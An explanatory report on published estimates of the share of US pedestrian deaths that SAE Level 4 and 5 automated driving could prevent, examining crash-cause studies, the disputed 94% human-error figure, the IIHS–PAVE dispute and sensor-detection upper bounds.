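# How many pedestrian deaths could automated driving prevent? The estimates and their assumptions about SAE Levels 4 and 5

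## Pedestrian deaths, the SAE levels and the arithmetic of an estimate

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged, including steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road, without human help. Such systems now carry passengers in several American cities. Because they do not drink, text or fall asleep, people have hoped for more than a decade that they would cut road deaths, and researchers have tried to estimate by how much. Published estimates of the share of pedestrian deaths they could prevent range from under 30% to over 90%. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about what the systems can do, where they can drive and how many vehicles have them.

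### Who dies, where and when

In 2024 motor vehicles killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States, 18% of the 39,254 people who died on its roads. This is the latest official count, from *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Pedestrian deaths rose from 5,494 in 2015, when they were 15% of all road deaths, to a peak of 7,593 in 2022. The count covers people on foot on public roads and excludes anyone on a skateboard or scooter or in a wheelchair.

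Deaths seem to have fallen again since. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, used state records to project 6,732 deaths for 2025, 7% fewer than the 7,237 the states counted for 2024. The state totals run about 2% above the federal ones, partly because some states include deaths in parking lots or more than 30 days after the crash, so 6,732 is not comparable with the federal figure of 7,080. The World Health Organization's 2023 status report on road safety estimated that roughly 270,000 pedestrians died worldwide in 2021, a little under a quarter of all road deaths.

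In 2024, 76% of US pedestrian deaths happened in the dark and 20% in daylight. By NHTSA's count, 84% were in urban areas and 73% were on the road away from an intersection. Another 18% were at intersections, and the rest were on shoulders, sidewalks, driveways and similar places.

Most pedestrian deaths happen on fast roads. In Jackson and colleagues' breakdown of the 2024 deaths, 63% were on arterials, the wide through roads that also have driveways and ordinary intersections, and under 9% were on local streets. Another 16.6% were on interstates and freeways, where hardly anyone is supposed to be walking. The victims there include road workers, tow-truck drivers and stranded motorists who had left their cars. The share of deaths that occurred after dark was 82% on the largest arterials and 55% on local streets.

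Speed explains a good deal of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reports in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022) that roads with speed limits of 40 mph or more had about a third of pedestrian crashes in 2019 and over 60% of the deaths. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) fits a curve of the risk of death against impact speed, using 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. On that curve, the risk is 10% at 31 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 90% at 53 mph.

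An automated system could reduce pedestrian deaths by a larger share than crashes, because braking from 42 mph to 31 mph before hitting someone doesn't prevent the crash but cuts the risk of death from 50% to 10%. It could also reduce deaths by a smaller share, because the typical pedestrian crash differs from the typical fatal one. Jackson and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2024, the pedestrian died in 1.1% of crashes with a turning vehicle, 11.9% of crashes with a vehicle going straight and 56.7% of crashes in which the pedestrian was crossing an expressway. A system that was excellent mainly at slow turns in daylight would therefore prevent many crashes but few deaths.

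Alcohol matters too, in pedestrians as well as drivers. NHTSA estimates that 15% of the fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024 involved a driver with a blood alcohol concentration at or above 0.08 grams per deciliter, the legal limit in nearly every state, and 27% involved a pedestrian at or above that level. An ADS would replace the drunk driver but would still encounter drunk pedestrians, who may step out without looking.

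### What the SAE levels classify

Estimates usually describe the technology by its SAE level. SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026 and replaced the edition of April 2021. Nearly all the research on pedestrian deaths therefore uses older editions, which go back to January 2014. The new edition keeps the six levels but changes the short description of each, and SAE warns that even the new descriptions are not the definitions.

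| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The person | Wherever the person can drive |
| 1 | A person, with help on steering or speed | The person, at any moment | Limited conditions |
| 2 | A person, who supervises while the system handles steering and speed | The person, at any moment | Limited conditions |
| 3 | The system | The person, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Limited conditions |
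| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | All conditions in which humans can drive |

The "limited conditions" are the system's operating domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which the designers meant the system to work. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

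Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system fails. At Level 3, someone in the vehicle must be ready to drive, and if that person does not respond, the vehicle may do no more than stop in its lane. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state without anyone's help, even after a complete loss of power.

Level 4 is the highest level in service, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, a comparison of automated and human crash rates. Their main example is Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. From 2021 to 2024, the years they studied, the operating domain of Waymo's driverless cars was limited to parts of a few cities and excluded freeways.

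Level 5 is Level 4 without those limits. The definition covers "all conditions in which humans can drive", so a Level 5 vehicle may stop in a blizzard that would also stop a human driver. No Level 5 vehicle has entered service, so every estimate for Level 5 concerns a hypothetical vehicle.

An SAE level also applies to the feature in use at a given moment, rather than to the car. A car with a Level 4 feature is not operating at Level 4 while its owner drives it by hand. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to, falls outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment, so a car with no other such feature is at Level 0. Some of the best evidence on preventing pedestrian deaths with vehicle technology therefore comes from vehicles that SAE does not regard as automated.

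A system's SAE level does not depend on how well it drives. SAE assigns roles according to the system's design. In its own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver, while neglecting it. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 robotaxi that hit a pedestrian every week would still be Level 4. The current text of J3016 states that the document "is not a safety standard", and the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also sets no requirements for the systems it classifies. J3016 does not specify how far the sensors must reach, how soon the brakes must come on or how many crashes per million miles are acceptable.

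An author who assumes "Level 5" has specified who drives and where, but must still decide how well the vehicle drives. One author may assume that it never fails to see a pedestrian and brakes at once, while another may assume that its camera detects almost nothing on an unlit road. Both can write "Level 5" in the abstract, but their estimates will differ widely.

In a study from about 2013 to 2016, "Level 4" may mean something close to SAE's Level 5. In 2013 NHTSA published its own scale, numbered 0 to 4, whose Level 4 was "full self-driving automation", meaning that the vehicle did all the driving for the entire trip. The US Department of Transportation switched to SAE's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. A reader who mistakes NHTSA's Level 4 for SAE's will think the author allowed for a limited operating domain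 when the author assumed there were no limits. The quickest check is whether the scale in the paper stops at 4.

### Three factors

Behind every estimate, whether or not the author writes it down, is one multiplication:

**share of deaths prevented = share of deaths inside the operating domain × automated share of driving there × effectiveness**

The share of deaths inside the operating domain is the fraction of all pedestrian deaths that happen, before any automation, on roads and in conditions where the system could have been driving. Suppose an ADS could handle every urban street in the country but no freeway. Rural areas account for 16% of pedestrian deaths, and interstates and freeways for 16.6%. Some deaths are in both groups, so the share inside this system's operating domain is between 67% and 83%, depending on how many.

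The automated share is the fraction of vehicle miles inside the domain that are driven by automated systems. It covers all vehicles, including trucks, so a scenario that automates every passenger car but no trucks has an automated share below 100%. Large trucks struck 7.5% of the pedestrians who died in 2024 in cases where the vehicle type was recorded.

Effectiveness is the proportion by which pedestrian deaths per mile fall when the system drives instead of a person in the same domain. If human drivers kill *h* pedestrians per billion miles in that domain and the system kills *s*, effectiveness is 1 − *s*/*h*. It is zero if the two rates are equal and negative if the system's rate is higher.

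If people drive *M* billion miles a year in the domain, pedestrian deaths there are *hM*. If the system takes over a fraction *A* of those miles, deaths become *h*(1 − *A*)*M* + *sAM*, which equals *hM*(1 − *AE*), where *E* = 1 − *s*/*h* is effectiveness. The system therefore prevents *hM* × *A* × *E* deaths. Dividing this by all pedestrian deaths in the country gives the share prevented as the product of the three factors.

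The derivation also holds only if total miles and the amount of walking stay the same and the remaining human drivers are as dangerous as before. The automated miles must also carry the average risk for the domain, which is doubtful. If robotaxis mostly replace daytime trips downtown while people keep driving on dark arterial roads, automating 30% of the miles would affect far fewer than 30% of the deaths.

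The remedy is to divide the domain by light, road type or speed, multiply within each part and add up the results. For example, IIHS found that automatic braking systems which detect pedestrians cut the risk of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark with some lighting, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. Those unlit roads had 14% of pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of fatal ones. Weighting the same results by fatal crashes instead of all crashes therefore lowers the overall effect from about 28% to about 21%. Even the lower figure rests on the generous assumption that, within each kind of lighting, the brakes prevent deaths as well as they prevent crashes.

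Hardly any study measures all three factors. Most estimate one carefully and set the others to 100%, sometimes without stating this assumption.

| Kind of study | What it works out | What it usually sets to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting driver errors | The share of deaths with a cause that automation would remove | Domain share, automated share, and success in every crash of that kind |
| Modelling what sensors detect | Effectiveness, from how many victims a sensor could have picked up in time | Domain share and automated share |
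| Replaying real crashes in simulation | Effectiveness in the reconstructed crashes | Automated share, and domain share within the sample |
| Measuring automatic braking | Effectiveness on the road, mostly for crashes | The share of vehicles with the system, which here takes the place of the automated share |
| Comparing robotaxis with human drivers | Effectiveness inside one fleet's domain | Nothing, as long as the result stays inside that domain |

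Counting driver errors fits the formula least well because it gives only the share of target crashes, those the technology could in principle affect. It doesn't measure how often the technology would prevent them, so the author supplies that rate, which is very often 100%.

Errors with robotaxi comparisons tend to arise after publication, when readers apply results from certain streets in certain cities to the whole country. A reader who takes the reported percentage as the share of pedestrian deaths that robotaxis would prevent nationwide is assuming that the domain share and the automated share are both 100%.

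### Upper bounds, forecasts and measured effects

The type of estimate also depends on which factors an author sets to 100%. An upper bound is the most that could be prevented if everything left out of the calculation went perfectly. For example, IIHS cites a 2019 estimate by Haus and colleagues that automatic braking could lower the risk of pedestrian death in the United States by 84% to 87% "when optimally designed", a condition on which the estimate depends heavily.

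A forecast needs realistic values for all three factors and a date, because the automated share will differ between 2035 and 2050. An upper bound still holds if the real benefit is only a quarter of it, but a forecast that far off would be wrong.

A measured effect compares vehicles already on the road. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with pedestrian-detecting brakes had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without them. That is less than a third of the 84% to 87%, but the larger figure is for deaths and assumes an ideal system. Cicchino's covers crashes of every severity and the systems that carmakers sold in model years 2017 to 2020. The gap therefore reflects both the different outcomes measured and a shortfall in performance, and only the second is evidence against the technology.

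Measured effects also have a weakness because deaths are rare. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The data covered crashes of all kinds, most of them between vehicles, and included no deaths. Waymo reports that its cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Jackson and colleagues count about 2.2 pedestrian deaths per billion vehicle miles nationally, and at that rate human drivers would have killed about 0.09 pedestrians over the same distance. The rate on city streets may well be higher, since the national figure includes long stretches of road where nobody walks. But even at several times the national rate, with or without a human driver, the most likely number of pedestrian deaths in a year of such driving is zero.

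## Estimates from the causes of crashes

Automated cars have not yet driven far enough for researchers to measure directly how many pedestrian deaths they prevent, so many researchers start from crashes involving human drivers. They classify each crash by the error or fault that caused it, decide which of those errors an automated driving system would not make, and count the crashes that would be avoided. The method needs only good crash records and some assumptions about the vehicle.

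Three well-known estimates of the share of crashes that automation could prevent, 94%, 72% and 33%, differ mainly because of their assumptions. All three are based on the same American crashes, which federal investigators examined between 2005 and 2007.

### The 94% figure

The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes goes back to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh. It draws on the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which investigators examined a national sample of 5,470 crashes. They listened to police and ambulance radio to reach the scene before anyone cleared it, then interviewed drivers and witnesses and inspected the vehicles and the road.

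NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, explains how investigators coded each crash as a chain of events. The "critical event" is the one that made the collision unavoidable even for a reasonably skilled driver, such as running off the edge of the road. The "critical reason" is the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure before it. Investigators normally chose one critical reason per crash, and NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be subjective.

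"Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey" assigns the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, with the reason unknown in the remaining 2%. Of the driver errors, 41% were failures to recognize a hazard, through inattention, distraction or not looking properly. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, 11% were mistakes in handling the car, and 7% were lapses such as falling asleep.

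NHTSA cautioned in the same summary that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Investigators in the survey gave different critical reasons for two similar crashes. In one, a woman accelerated her pickup truck past a minivan in heavy rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, but investigators chose driving too fast for the rain, a driver error, as the critical reason. Alexandra Mueller, a research scientist at IIHS, described the other crash in her talk *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). A Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tires hydroplaned on a wet downhill curve and struck a utility pole. Investigators chose the tires as the critical reason and listed excessive speed for the conditions among the associated factors.

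Both vehicles were going too fast on a wet road with worn rear tires, yet only the pickup's crash counts toward the 94%. It is also far from clear that automation would have prevented the pickup's crash, because the system would have had to detect the worn tires, or at least allow for them, and slow down.

Officials dropped these qualifications when they promoted automated driving. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, wrote in a federal policy document that human error was the major factor in 94% of all fatal crashes, according to Popular Science, but the survey was not a study of fatal crashes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has testified in Washington on the safety of automated driving, told AutoVision News that people take the 94% figure to mean computers will be almost 20 times safer. If 94% of crashes vanished, 6% would remain, or about one in 17.

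In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigation agency, asked the Transportation Department to stop using the 94 percent figure. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she called it dangerous because it relieves everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. The figure was then on NHTSA's website, in a section about the promise of automated vehicles. NHTSA removed it within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

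Researchers still used the 94% figure. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) points to several papers that cite it as a reason to expect automation to reduce deaths. For *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022), researchers surveyed British and Japanese attitudes and told participants that driverless cars would reduce accidents by an estimated 90% to 94%. That range, presented to the public as a forecast, is very close to the share of crashes usually attributed to human error.

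Percentages like this predate the survey, and they do not all count the same errors. Stanford CIS (2013), a page from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, lists a 1980 British study that found human error or impairment to be the main factor in 95% of crashes. That figure includes errors by pedestrians, which replacing the driver does not prevent.

### Pedestrians in the survey

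The survey provides very little information about pedestrian deaths. It sampled only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and brought both an ambulance and the police. At least one of the first three vehicles involved also had to be a car or other light passenger vehicle that needed towing because of damage. A car that hits a pedestrian can often still be driven, so the towing rule probably excluded many fatal pedestrian crashes.

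The crashes that qualified were quite unlike pedestrian deaths. By NHTSA's count, 71% of them happened in daylight, whereas 76% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark. Few of the crashes were fatal, and 0.8% of the drivers involved died. The survey's files include some pedestrians, but the published table of people involved has rows only for drivers and passengers, and the table of critical reasons has no row for pedestrians. If a pedestrian stepped into the road without looking, investigators could only assign the critical reason to the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings, or leave it unknown.

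The 94% figure therefore doesn't show what share of pedestrian deaths could be prevented. Drivers may well make mistakes in most pedestrian deaths too, but this survey doesn't measure that.

### Removing some errors and keeping others

Three IIHS researchers studied the same crashes in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). They asked how many would still happen if automated vehicles saw better than people and never got drunk or tired, but otherwise drove the way people do. They sorted all the driver-related factors that had contributed to the crashes into five groups, rather than relying on the single critical reason.

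| Kind of error | Examples | Share of all crashes | Does it disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% with no other kind of driver error | Yes, if it is the only kind |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, sleep, a medical emergency | 10% | Yes |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal maneuvers, following too closely | 41% | No |
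| Execution and performance | A wrong evasive maneuver, overcorrecting | 23% | No |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or what someone else will do | 17% | No |

The two groups that disappear add up to 33%. The other three add up to more than the remaining 67% because they overlap. For example, a driver can speed, misjudge a gap and then swerve the wrong way in the same crash.

The 33% depends on the rule for perception errors. If a driver was looking at a phone and also speeding, Mueller and colleagues counted the crash as one that automation would not prevent, because they assumed the automated car would speed as well. This rule is stricter than it needs to be, since better perception alone would have prevented the crash if an attentive driver going at the same speed would have stopped in time. It is hard to tell from a list of contributing factors how many crashes were like that.

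Other assumptions raise the figure. According to *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), IIHS's announcement of the study, the researchers assumed that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. In the three-factor formula, this sets both the operating domain and the automated share to 100%, which amounts to a national fleet at Level 5.

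IIHS estimated that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if the vehicles drive too much like people, a condition that many news reports omitted. To prevent the rest, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for instance by making the car go more slowly than a human driver would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

### The industry's reply

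Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020), a coalition of automated vehicle companies and advocacy groups, objected on the day the study came out. It argued that its members can program their vehicles never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviors the study linked to 38% of crashes. PAVE added that 38% to the third of crashes the study considered preventable and got 72%. It used 34% for the third, the figure from the study's first version, which put perception errors at 24%, according to Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*. With the 33% in the journal version, the total is 71%.

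In a blog post reported in Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE said that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed. This is a strong reply to IIHS's worry that passengers' preferences would shape how the cars drive. *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crashes* (Bellon, 2020) reports that companies also rejected the idea that their cars would be no better than people at evasive maneuvers.

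The addition is less sound because the 38% is itself the sum of 23% for speeding and 15% for illegal maneuvers, and Mueller notes that a single crash may have had several such factors. A driver who ran a red light at 20 mph over the limit is counted in both percentages. If every driver who made an illegal maneuver was also speeding, the two behaviors together account for 23% of crashes and the total falls to 56%. The sum PAVE had in mind therefore lies between 56% and 71%.

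Even that range depends on the assumption that each of these crashes would have been avoided at a lawful speed. A crash recorded as involving speeding might also involve a wrong guess about what someone else would do, and could have happened at the limit too. IIHS's planning errors also include driving too fast for the conditions, which a car can do without exceeding the limit. Programming a car to obey a posted limit is easy, but choosing a safe speed is much harder on the kind of road where pedestrians tend to die, such as an unlit arterial with a 40 mph limit where someone may be crossing in dark clothes.

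PAVE also described the study's 34% as a share of road deaths, when it was a share of crashes. For pedestrians, this distinction may favor the industry, because the risk of death climbs steeply with impact speed, so a car that never speeds could prevent a larger share of pedestrian deaths than of crashes. Drunk driving may also be a more common factor in pedestrian deaths. NHTSA reports drunk drivers in 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes, compared with 10% for all kinds of incapacitation combined in the IIHS sample. Nobody has recalculated the 33% or the 72% for pedestrian deaths to account for these differences, and both numbers would probably change.

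Both sides used the same data but disagreed about how the vehicle would drive, and either version could count as Level 5. Waymo's later record suggests that the "drives like people" assumption was too pessimistic, at least for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that its driverless cars crashed far less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas, although their comparison included many crashes too minor for the 2005–2007 survey.

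### Studies of pedestrian crashes

In *The potential impacts of automated vehicles on pedestrian safety*, Utriainen (2020) examined 40 crashes in Finland in which a vehicle with a human driver hit and killed a pedestrian, and assessed case by case which ones Level 4 vehicles could have avoided. These crashes fit the question much better than the American survey because every case is a pedestrian death and investigators had already studied each one in depth.

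Takaguchi and colleagues cite the result as a reduction of up to 73% in pedestrian crashes, but the study covered fatal crashes, which are a small and unusual part of all pedestrian crashes. People repeating the figure can also easily drop the words "up to". The sample is small, at 40 cases. If the 73% is a share of those cases, it represents 29 crashes, and changing the verdict on one would change the figure by 2.5 percentage points. Even if the 40 were a random sample and every verdict were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 84%.

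Winter adds a larger uncertainty. Utriainen notes that snowfall and short days make driving harder for automated vehicles in a country like Finland, and that it was uncertain what conditions the first Level 4 vehicles could handle. If a system's operating domain excludes snowfall and a person drives on snowy days, the system prevents none of the deaths on those days.

In another Finnish study, Malin, Silla and colleagues at the VTT Technical Research Centre estimated what share of the country's crashes Level 3 passenger cars could affect if everyone had one. A system for motorways could affect at most 3.1% of road deaths, and one for the urban areas of the four largest cities at most 1.1%. These percentages cover all road users rather than pedestrians alone, so they can't be compared directly with the 73%. They also make no allowance for how often the system would fail. Still, they suggest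 that a system with a narrow domain may save very few lives nationally, even if it prevents most of the crashes it can affect.

Morris, Haworth and colleagues (2021) also focused on location in *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. They compared crash records from Great Britain and Australia to find the situations in which automated vehicles would have to cope with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They did not estimate how many crashes automation would prevent.

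In Britain in 2019, 45% of 21,836 pedestrian casualties occurred away from an intersection and 31.5% at T-junctions. Among 648 pedestrian casualties in the Australian state of Queensland, 53% occurred away from an intersection, rising to 57% among those killed or seriously injured. In the United States, 73% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred away from an intersection. The three sets of records may define an intersection differently. Queensland's figures, for instance, count driveways as intersections.

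Morris and colleagues expect automated vehicles to help people at marked crossings, because such vehicles are more likely than human drivers to obey signals and signs. But about half of British pedestrian accidents happen away from crossing facilities, many of them where parked vehicles block the driver's view. This limits the industry's argument about obeying the rules, because a vehicle that obeys them can still hit a child who runs out from between two parked cars.

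### From a removed error to a prevented death

Estimating from the causes of crashes means assuming that if a driver's error contributed to a crash, a vehicle that doesn't make that error would not have crashed. David Shinar, one of the researchers behind an influential study of crashes in Indiana in the 1970s, said that people often cited it for the wrong reason. As quoted by Visual Expert, a consultant's website, he explained that the study had identified behavior that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident. Knowing what the driver could have done doesn't establish whether a machine in the same position would do it, or whether something other than the driver's behavior could have prevented the crash just as well.

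In a hypothetical crash, a driver doing 40 mph is looking at a phone when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 65 feet ahead, and the car hits the pedestrian without slowing. An investigator would record inattention, and the simplest version of the method would count the crash as preventable. An automated system that reacted in half a second and braked hard, at 0.7 g, would still hit the pedestrian, but at about 29 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, that reduces the risk of death from a little under 50% to less than 10%. The system would probably have saved a life without preventing the crash. The pedestrian might still have died if they had stepped out closer to the car, or if the system had failed to detect a dark figure at night.

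The method can also underestimate how many crashes automated driving could prevent. In one crash in the survey, overgrown branches hid a stop sign and a driver went straight through the intersection. Investigators assigned the critical reason to the sign, so the crash falls outside the 94%. An automated car with a map of stop signs might well have stopped. Quick braking could also save some pedestrians whom a blameless human driver would have hit. The 94% is therefore not an upper bound, although people often treat it as one.

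Pedestrians' own actions also complicate the estimates. Brill and colleagues cite an analysis in which about 53% of pedestrian collisions arose because the pedestrian either did not receive safety-critical information or did not recognize it. Automation could make this problem better or worse. A car that always yields in the same way is easier to predict, but pedestrians who rely on eye contact with the driver lose that cue when the driver's seat is empty.

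Even when an automated vehicle identifies a pedestrian, it may be unable to judge what that person intends to do (Utriainen and Pöllänen, 2020). *Prioritizing Safety or Traffic Flow?* considers vehicles that put safety first and vehicles that put traffic flow first. A car that slows for everyone standing near the curb will hit fewer people but frustrate its passengers. If it slows only when it expects someone to cross, it will sometimes guess wrong. Vehicles with the same sensors and the same SAE level could therefore prevent quite different numbers of deaths, depending on how cautious their designers make them.

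Automated systems also make mistakes of their own, which records of past crashes don't include. Suppose human drivers kill *h* pedestrians per billion miles, and automation would prevent a share *p* of those deaths but cause *n* new deaths for every death today, over the same miles. The automated rate is then *h*(1 − *p*) + *hn*, and effectiveness, the proportional fall in the rate, is *p* − *n*. If automation prevented 71% of the deaths and added new ones equal to 10% of the old total, the net reduction would be 61%. Counting the causes of past crashes gives an estimate of *p* but assumes that *n* is zero.

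Crash files can't be used to estimate *n*, because they leave out the occasions when a human driver noticed something odd and avoided a crash. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* makes this argument against the 94% figure, saying that what matters is whether automated vehicles will compensate for problems on the road at least as well as people do, while making fewer mistakes themselves. They may make some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, its automated system failed to predict that she would cross and then failed to take the right evasive action, which are predicting and execution errors in the institute's table.

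Templeton (2020), a critic of the IIHS estimate, argues in *IIHS is wrong* that safety should be studied by looking at overall risk instead of specific incidents. Koopman told AutoVision News that it would take a hundred million miles or more of driving to see whether the predicted fall in fatality rates comes true. Pedestrian deaths are rarer than traffic deaths overall, so testing a prediction about them would take far more miles.

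## Estimates from what sensors can detect

In a 2019 paper in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine*, Tabitha Combs, Laura Sandt, Michael Clamann and Noreen McDonald examined whether automated vehicles would have detected pedestrians who were killed, which can't be determined from knowing that a driver was drunk or distracted. They compared the recorded conditions of nearly 5,000 US pedestrian deaths with the known limits of cameras, lidar and radar. They estimated that automated vehicles could have prevented from under 30% to over 90% of the deaths, depending on the sensors.

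### How cameras, lidar and radar detect people

Camera images are detailed enough for software to distinguish a person from a signpost, but at night a camera depends on headlights and street lamps. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional outline of whatever they hit. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, and can measure how fast an object is moving toward or away from the car. Its picture is much coarser, and a human body reflects little of the signal.

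The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates cameras "poor" at night but lidar and radar "very good". In bad weather, it rates cameras and lidar "poor" but radar "very good". Because the sensors have different weaknesses, developers often combine data from them, a method called sensor fusion.

### The calculation

Combs and colleagues started from NHTSA's census of fatal crashes for 2015. They removed deaths that did not result directly from the crash's first harmful event (McDonald, Combs and colleagues, 2018, *Connected and Automated Vehicles and Safety of Vulnerable Road Users*). They also removed unusual cases, such as domestic disputes and unoccupied vehicles. That left 4,773 deaths, according to the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's slides for a 2018 conference talk, *Autonomous Vehicles and Safety of Vulnerable Road Users*.

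They then set aside 130 deaths as physically unavoidable because the road was slick or a hidden pedestrian darted out. For the remaining 4,643, they checked five conditions and applied a rule for which sensors each condition disables.

| Condition | Share of the 4,643 deaths | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or low light | 76% | Fails | Works | Works |
| Fog or precipitation | 10% | Fails | Fails | Works |
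| Wet or reflective surface | 14% | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Pedestrian visible only at close range | 10% | Works | Fails | Works |
| Stationary pedestrian | 6% | Works | Works | Fails |

A death can fall under several conditions, or under none. The final step is a division:

**maximum share prevented = deaths in conditions where the sensor set works ÷ 4,773**

The rule counts no deaths in the dark as preventable by a camera, which excludes 76% of the 4,643 deaths, or about 3,529. The remaining 1,114 daylight deaths are 23% of 4,773. Any of these that occurred in rain or fog lower the figure further.

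The same arithmetic sets limits for the other sensor sets, although the exact values depend on how much the conditions overlap. The published results are ranges. The combined results make sense only if a set of sensors counts as working whenever at least one sensor in it works.

| Sensor set | When it fails | Limits implied by the percentages | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Darkness, bad weather or a reflective surface | 0–23% | Under 30% |
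| Lidar | Bad weather, a reflective surface or close range | 64–84% | 70–89% |
| Camera and lidar | Bad weather or a reflective surface, or close range in the dark | 64–84% | 70–89% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | A stationary pedestrian whom neither the camera nor the lidar can detect | 91–97% | 90% or more |

Adding a camera to lidar helps only with pedestrians at close range in daylight and good weather, so the estimates with and without a camera fall in the same band. The camera makes more difference for minors. About a quarter of the minors who died were at close range, which lowers the estimate for lidar alone to between 50% and 69%. A smaller share of minors than of adults died in the dark, so a camera could have detected some of those the lidar missed.

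The final increase, to 90% or more, depends entirely on radar. Under these rules radar fails only when the pedestrian is stationary, which happens in 6% of cases, so a car with radar and no other sensor would score at least 91%. Combs and colleagues did not recommend such a car, and they noted that radar also has trouble detecting small or partly hidden pedestrians, which they considered a firm limit on its usefulness. But none of their five conditions covers a pedestrian's size, so the calculation leaves out that weakness.

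The project report gives different counts from the slides. It lists 4,241 relevant deaths with complete data, of which 3,386 were "theoretically preventable". On those counts no sensor set could exceed 80%, which contradicts the result of 90% or more in the same chapter. This is probably because the report also removed deaths involving impaired or distracted drivers and police pursuits from the preventable count, on the ground that automation would make such cases obsolete. An automated vehicle might well prevent those deaths, so it makes little sense to subtract them from the numerator and leave them in the denominator. The slides' counts are compatible with all the published results.

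The larger count, 4,773, covers about 87% of the 5,494 pedestrian deaths that NHTSA now reports for 2015. Automation might also have prevented some of the other deaths, such as those of people struck in the later stages of a pile-up, but the study gives no estimate for them.

### An upper bound for a Level 5 fleet

Combs and colleagues list their assumptions in the slides. They replace every vehicle that struck a pedestrian with an automated one that has the best sensors available, regardless of price (the most advanced lidar then cost about $85,000 per vehicle). They assume that the software interprets every signal perfectly, that the vehicle performs perfectly, and that there is always a maneuver that would save the pedestrian. They also assume that pedestrians behave as they did before and that the technology brings no new dangers.

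These assumptions describe a Level 5 fleet, so the domain share and the automated share in the three-factor formula are both 100%. Effectiveness then equals the share of deaths in which a sensor could have detected the victim. The result is the most that better detection could achieve under the sensor rules, and McDonald and colleagues call it an upper limit on expectations.

The upper limit would be lower for a Level 4 fleet. In *Closing the Gap* (Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety, 2018), the record of her talk, Combs points out that such vehicles were limited to mapped urban areas. The slides classify 954 of the 4,773 deaths as rural, so a fleet confined to cities would miss a fifth of the deaths even if its sensors never failed.

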